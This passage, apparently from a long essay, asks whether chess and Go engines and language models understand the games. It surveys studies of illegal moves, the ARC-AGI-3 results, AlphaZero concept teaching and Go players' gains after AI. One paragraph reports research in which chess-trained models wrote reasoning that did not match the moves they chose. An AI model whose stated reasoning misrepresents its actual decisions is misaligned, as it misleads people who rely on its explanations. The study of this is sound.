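If its errors were independent, a model that makes legal moves 99.5 per cent of the time would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18 per cent of 40-move games. At GPT-5's minimal setting, where 91.9 per cent of moves were legal, nearly every such game would contain one. Experienced players sometimes make illegal moves too, usually by overlooking a check when short of time, but less often.

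Models make far more of these errors when a position is unfamiliar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the first set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They made the second set by playing ten random moves for each side, and the third by placing the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random. The table shows how often two models proposed an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

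| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces scattered at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The researchers also counted an answer as illegal if they couldn't read it as a move. This affected 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers overall, so its figures partly reflect bad formatting. Gemini had hardly any such answers, but its errors rose just as steeply.

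The rules are the same in all three sets. Chase and Simon's master presumably still knew how a bishop moves when the pieces were scattered. A player whose moves are mostly legal in familiar positions and mostly illegal in strange ones seems to have learned which moves usually go with which positions, rather than how the pieces move. The language models' failure resembles KataGo's trouble with rings, except that KataGo misjudges positions rather than breaking the rules. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, which made no illegal moves, but we can't learn anything about its network from that, because an engine's ordinary code allows only legal moves.

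With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of about 0.12 of a pawn per move in the common positions and three pawns in the scattered ones, counting an illegal move as a loss of ten. It also wrote five times as much in working out its moves. The researchers think that reasoning mainly helps a model to use what it remembers. That conclusion may be premature, because strange positions can be harder in themselves. Leela's average loss was also about 14 times as large in its worst set as in its best. The number of illegal moves is better evidence, since checking whether a move is legal takes the same few steps in any position. But those counts come from models with little or no reasoning, and the newest models reason at length in the games where they do best.

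### Whether the explanations match the moves

Language models will explain any move on request, and reasoning models write out their reasoning before choosing one. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which then led the chess ranking, refers to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Kelly, who works for Google DeepMind, takes this as a sign of strategic thinking and compares it with human play.

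As with the probes, king safety may appear in the model's reasoning without influencing the move. These models have read many comments that pair strong moves with phrases about king safety, so they could attach such a phrase to almost any move.

*ChessQA* (2025) describes tests that check comments against a chess engine. These tests can show whether a comment is true of the position, but not whether it gives the reason the move was played. A spectator may give an excellent explanation of Kasparov's move that has nothing to do with why Kasparov played it.

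*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives more direct evidence by comparing language models trained on chess in several ways. Models that first learned to name the best move, and then received rewards for good moves, played best but wrote reasoning that didn't match the moves they chose. Models that first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves. So a model can play chess well and explain its play badly, but this depends on how it was trained. A further test would be to change one step in the written reasoning, such as a claim that a knight is pinned, and see whether the move changes too. Karvonen ran a similar test when he deleted a pawn from his network's internal board.

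People would not pass such tests perfectly either. McDermott gives the example of recognising a spoken word, where all we can say is that it sounded familiar. A player whose explanation doesn't match the cause of its move may therefore still understand the game, but the explanation is poor evidence that it does.

### Games without instructions

The obvious way to test whether a program understands more than the games it has practised is to give it a new one. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a set from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without rules or a stated aim. Players have to work out how to win by trying things and noticing what changes. AlphaZero couldn't play them, because its search has to be given the rules.

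Language models did almost as badly at first. R&D World reports that every leading system scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50 per cent, although people had been able to solve every game. At that point, the complaint about narrowness looked stronger than ever, since even models with a great deal of general knowledge could do almost nothing in an unfamiliar game.

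Six months later it looked much weaker. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's context, and in that run it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test.

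The second harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on what it has already worked out. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so 62.7 per cent is the fair figure for comparing models. There is a case for using the higher score to compare the model with people, because human players can remember their reasoning between moves, but that score measures the model and its memory system together.

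How Astra played matters as much as the score. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan ahead. This is close to the ability Marcus said AlphaGo Zero lacked, learning the rules of a new game without a programmer to supply them.

AlphaZero and KataGo are as narrow as ever, and Astra's success doesn't change that. But it does show that a machine can play games it wasn't built for. The same model can also play chess at club level and talk about it afterwards, which answers McDermott's complaint about conversation, though not the one about picking up a piece.

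Part of the objection applies even to Astra. The ARC games are abstract, take place in turns and leave plenty of time to think, so they are very different from a room on fire. Their general format had also been public for six months, so developers could have prepared their models for games of this kind. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, far more than people needed to solve the games. Working out a new game is also a different skill from playing an old one well, and Astra's chess rating is still more than a thousand points below Stockfish's, as far as one can compare the two scales.

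### The engine that can't speak and the player that can

An impossible chess position shows the contrast between engines and language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave several models a position with a white pawn on g1, which is impossible because White's pawns start on the second rank and only move forward. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and correctly explained why, while Stockfish evaluated White as about five pawns ahead.

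Stockfish would beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in every game. Without reasoning, this version of Gemini is rated 361 on the Lichess-based list, slightly below the player that moves at random. Yet Haugeland would have preferred Gemini's answer, because Gemini insisted that the pieces follow the rules and said what was wrong. Not every model that can talk does this. DeepSeek Chat called the same position a certain win for White, and GPT-5.1 put White two and a half pawns ahead.

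Stockfish understands chess far better than any language model or person if understanding means finding good moves. But if it means knowing that a knight is a piece in a game people play, or why a beginner shouldn't bring the queen out early, a language model understands a good deal and Stockfish understands nothing. The rudimentary social grounding that Lyre granted to translation programs would also apply to language models, but not to Stockfish.

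We make a similar distinction between people. A chess coach may be much weaker than her best pupil but better at explaining why a move is bad, and most of us would say each understands something the other doesn't. But the coach's explanations are valuable only because she can apply them. If she explained pins well but moved a pinned knight whenever the position looked unusual, her pupils would suspect that her explanations came from a book. The models that broke the rules in half of the scattered positions resemble that coach. The newest models, which reason at length and nearly always move legally in ordinary games, are more like a real coach of modest strength.

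A language model could be combined with Stockfish to explain the moves Stockfish chooses. The pair would play better than any person and could also discuss the game. Kurzweil might say that the whole system understands chess even if neither part does. But the part that explained a move would not be the part that chose it. Stockfish supplies lines and scores, as Deep Blue's printouts did, so the language model would have to supply the reasons itself.

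## Whether doing the job better by other means makes the question idle

A coach who needs a good move for tomorrow's game can get one from Stockfish without deciding whether Stockfish understands chess. Some people conclude that the dispute is idle. They use Dijkstra's submarines to argue that a machine does something other than thinking, and does the job better, so it hardly matters what that something is. Their claim is about usefulness rather than words, and whether it holds depends on what people want the machine for.

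### Birds and aeroplanes

People had made the same point about flight long before Dijkstra mentioned submarines. In the early 1960s, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation compared thinking machines with flying machines in his paper *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. The AI researchers Hayes and Ford developed the comparison in detail in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995).

Hayes and Ford write that people tried for centuries to fly by copying birds. Inventors gave their machines beaks and flapping wings, and a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still included the flapping wing. They think this made sense at the time, because nobody knew how birds flew and the beak might have kept them steady.

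On their account, progress came when engineers stopped trying to build a bird and worked on separate problems, such as lift, sideways balance and getting enough power for the weight. The Wright brothers solved these one at a time, using box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins. Experiments with artificial wings also led to the idea of the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift. A gull's wing is too flexible and complicated to have suggested the idea, but anyone who knows about aerofoils can see that it is one.

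Hayes and Ford thought Turing's test had set AI researchers the task of imitating people, as if aircraft designers had been told to imitate birds. To pass, a program would have to hide its speed at arithmetic, which is one of the things that make computers useful. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same comparison with flight in their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, joking that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons. Hayes and Ford also didn't mind if a program could do only one thing, since nobody objects to that in other machines.

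The Wright brothers did copy birds in one respect, which makes the history a little less simple than the lesson. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers steered their aircraft by twisting its wings.

### A theory of lift, but not of thinking

Birds and aeroplanes obey the same theory, which for steady flight comes down to one formula:

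lift = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wings and C a number that depends on their shape and angle. If C is 0.5, a gliding gull that weighs one kilogram and has 0.2 square metres of wing has to move at about 13 metres per second to stay up. With the same C, a jumbo jet of 300 tonnes with 525 square metres of wing, flying where the air is a third as dense, needs about 240 metres per second. Both speeds are roughly right. So engineers who say that gulls and jets do the same thing by different means can specify exactly what both do.

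Hayes and Ford believe that computer science does for thinking what aerodynamics does for flight. I think this is the weakest step in their argument. The theory of computation applies to everything a computer does, including choosing moves at random, so we can't use it to decide which computations count as thinking. Nor can we use it to predict, from descriptions of Kasparov's brain and Stockfish's code, how well each will play. No other theory that would let us do this is generally accepted.

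Engineers have a theory of lift, so they know that feathers are only one way of getting it. Nobody can say with the same confidence which features of human thought thinking could do without. Having a body, being conscious or caring about the result may be unnecessary to thinking, as feathers are to flight, or essential to it, as lift is.

A defender of the comparison could reply that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a full theory of lift. The brothers had wind tunnel measurements, and spectators could see that the machine had left the ground. The reply is a good one for any job where success is as easy to see.

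### If the job is winning

Engines do the job of winning at chess far better than people, and researchers are now so sure of this that they use engines to measure how well people play. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, for example, judges human moves by Stockfish 17's evaluations. The researchers needed those evaluations to be accurate, and it made no difference whether Stockfish understood them.

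But many of the people who first worked on computer chess hoped to learn from it how thinking works. For them, a machine that won had not done the job if they learned nothing from it.

### McCarthy and the racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study inheritance. McCarthy, who had defended the possibility of machine understanding against Searle, took up the comparison in *AI as Sport* (1997), a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory. He complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

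McCarthy lists three things that human players do and that programs will need to do for problems harder than chess. One is to consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes rejected a good move, and from about 1969 programmers relied on faster computers to examine every move. McCarthy later added that Deep Blue did skip some moves deep in its search. Another is to remember that a move failed in a similar position and not reconsider it unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program could do this, but the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.

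People also divide the board into parts, study each one and then think about how the parts affect one another. McCarthy imagines chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thinks people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs could no longer search deeply. Suppose the wide board has four separate fights with 30 possible moves in each. Looking six moves ahead on the whole board means considering 120^6, or about 3 trillion, sequences, while a player who studies each fight separately considers only 4 × 30^6, or about 3 billion.

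McCarthy wanted tournaments that severely limited computation, perhaps to one second per move on identical personal computers. A program could then win only by computing more efficiently.

Larry Taylor, an AI researcher, had already answered such complaints the day after the match, in a mailing-list exchange titled *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Taylor and Bringsjord, 1997). He wrote that the field aimed to solve hard engineering problems as well as to model human thought. He thought that denying Deep Blue was artificial intelligence because it didn't work as people do was like denying that the Wright brothers had achieved artificial flight. This is fair, but McCarthy would have agreed that Deep Blue was an achievement. He was complaining about what researchers had neglected to learn while building it.

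A better reply is that the competition to build winning programs eventually produced some science. DeepMind built AlphaZero to win, and it brought back selective search. McCarthy had also said that dividing the board was absolutely necessary in Go. AlphaGo became stronger than any person without a procedure for doing so, though its network may have learned something similar. Researchers have also cut connections in Leela's network to find out whether it looks ahead, using a program built to win for scientific study, much as McCarthy wanted. He was still right about Deep Blue's generation of programs, and what researchers learn about Leela isn't yet knowledge about people.

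### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Engines might also teach people to play better, and understanding seems to matter more for that job. Roycroft got little from a perfect endgame table because it gave him answers without reasons. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

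They treated a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, which gives every position a score for how strongly the concept is present. A probe needs examples that people have already labelled, but nobody could label ideas that people didn't have. The researchers used AlphaZero's search instead. In any position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others, so they looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step:

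v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ the activations for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ those for the position at the same point in a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose one activation is 2 and then 3 along the preferred line but stays at 1 along the rejected one, while the others show no consistent difference. A weight of 1 on that activation and 0 on the rest satisfies the rule. Many lists would satisfy it, so the researchers chose the one whose weights have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs, which leaves most of them at zero. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

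To improve their chances of finding something new, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different best moves. They also checked where AlphaZero's games varied more than human ones. On the raw board, positions from the two sets of games varied in about the same number of independent ways, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people. In the network's nineteenth layer, AlphaZero's positions varied in more ways than people's, 8,269 compared with 7,857.

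The researchers then discarded concepts that couldn't be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

They then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages. Passing the second stage shows that a concept is poorly represented in records of human games, but it doesn't show that no player ever thought of it.

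Four grandmasters then took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
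| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gives 44 per cent, which fits 7 out of 16. Together the four went from 25 to 46 per cent.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of the four new ones afterwards.

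### How much four grandmasters can show

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is small. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12 (roughly, how much such an average would vary by chance). These figures seem inconsistent, because eight gains and two losses totalling 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32, unless the researchers calculated it in some other way. With an error that large, the average gain would be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement but much weaker.

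The researchers also didn't have any grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, although they made that comparison with their computer student. We therefore can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think it is less likely for players who search for unusual ideas every day. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

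Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played something else. The researchers suggest that familiar strategies still influenced the grandmasters after they had learned the concept. Something similar happens in Leela's network when one of its layers favours a sacrifice but the complete network plays a quiet move.

If the result holds up, AlphaZero contains something a tablebase lacks, because examples chosen using its own way of grouping positions helped people with positions they hadn't seen. But the researchers did all the teaching. They found the concepts and picked the examples, and even they could describe the concepts only roughly. The fact that people learned from AlphaZero doesn't show that it understands chess, since people also learn geology from rocks.

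### Go players before and after AlphaGo

Go professionals have been learning from machines for ten years. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used the Go program KataGo to compare each player's chance of winning after the move played with the chance after KataGo's own choice. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply once programs became stronger than people in 2016 and 2017.

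The moves also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so games that departed from the record earlier scored higher. These scores tend to fall over time because every new game adds to the record, but they rose after the strong programs arrived.

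The next table shows how the quality of new moves changed on the study's index. The baseline is the quality of other moves before the strong programs appeared.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved much more than other moves but were still slightly worse on average. Players seem to have become better at telling which new moves were worth playing, since playing more of them would not by itself explain the improvement.

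Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had merely memorised what the programs do. About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices also improved. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. It may still explain some of it, since a move that isn't KataGo's first choice may be its second, which players could also have memorised.

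A before-and-after comparison can't by itself show that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes better evidence from another study by Shin's group. Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also reports a study by Choi and others in which play began to improve when a free program came out in early 2017, almost a year after AlphaGo beat Lee. Using a program to analyse their own positions may therefore have helped players more than watching AlphaGo win.

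### Copying, and what chess players gained

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the top-ranked player Ke Jie, after losing to AlphaGo in 2017, said computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go. Game records suggest that he was too hard on his predecessors. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero over the last 300 years of games. The match rate rises steeply from 2017, which suggests that players also copy programs.

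Later studies make the change look more gradual. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. Its main measures cover just the first two moves, so later moves could have changed more. Beheim also gives an example of copying that did not involve computers. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move, and professionals soon stopped playing it, although it had won a respectable share of games.

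Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of different groups and areas depend on one another. Professionals now leave more interdependent groups and areas unsettled at once than they did in the 1980s and 1990s. But this increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. AlphaGo may have sped up a change that was already under way, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

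In chess the new programs seem to have made less difference, although the world champion Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades, but no significant effect of neural networks on the best players so far. One likely reason is that chess players already had engines stronger than themselves, while Go players had none before 2016.

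Bilalić and colleagues also report that West German players, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly could not. Those machines relied on search and hand-written evaluation. A practice partner can evidently help people improve without containing new ideas or understanding chess in any demanding sense.

A program that could explain its moves might be a better teacher. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents LoGos, a general language model that reasons about Go in words and, according to its developers, plays about as well as a professional. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that explanations in English could help people learn faster from surprising moves. Researchers could test this by giving some pupils the explanations and others only the moves, then comparing how well each group does in new positions.

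### When the method makes a difference

Hayes and Ford doubted that any aeroplane would ever land on a branch. This matters to someone who wants to land in a tree, but not to someone who only wants to cross a lake. Similarly, how a chess or Go engine finds its moves makes little difference to its user in ordinary games. It matters when the method handles a position badly, as with the rings that fool Go programs, or when there is too little computing power for a deep search.

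The question also matters to anyone who uses an engine to judge other players. Shin and colleagues could trust KataGo's evaluations of millions of ordinary opening moves. A teacher reviewing a pupil's game can usually trust them too, but if a large group forms a ring, she should count its liberties herself. She has no such practical reason to ask whether KataGo enjoys winning, because as far as anyone knows the answer would not change any of its moves.
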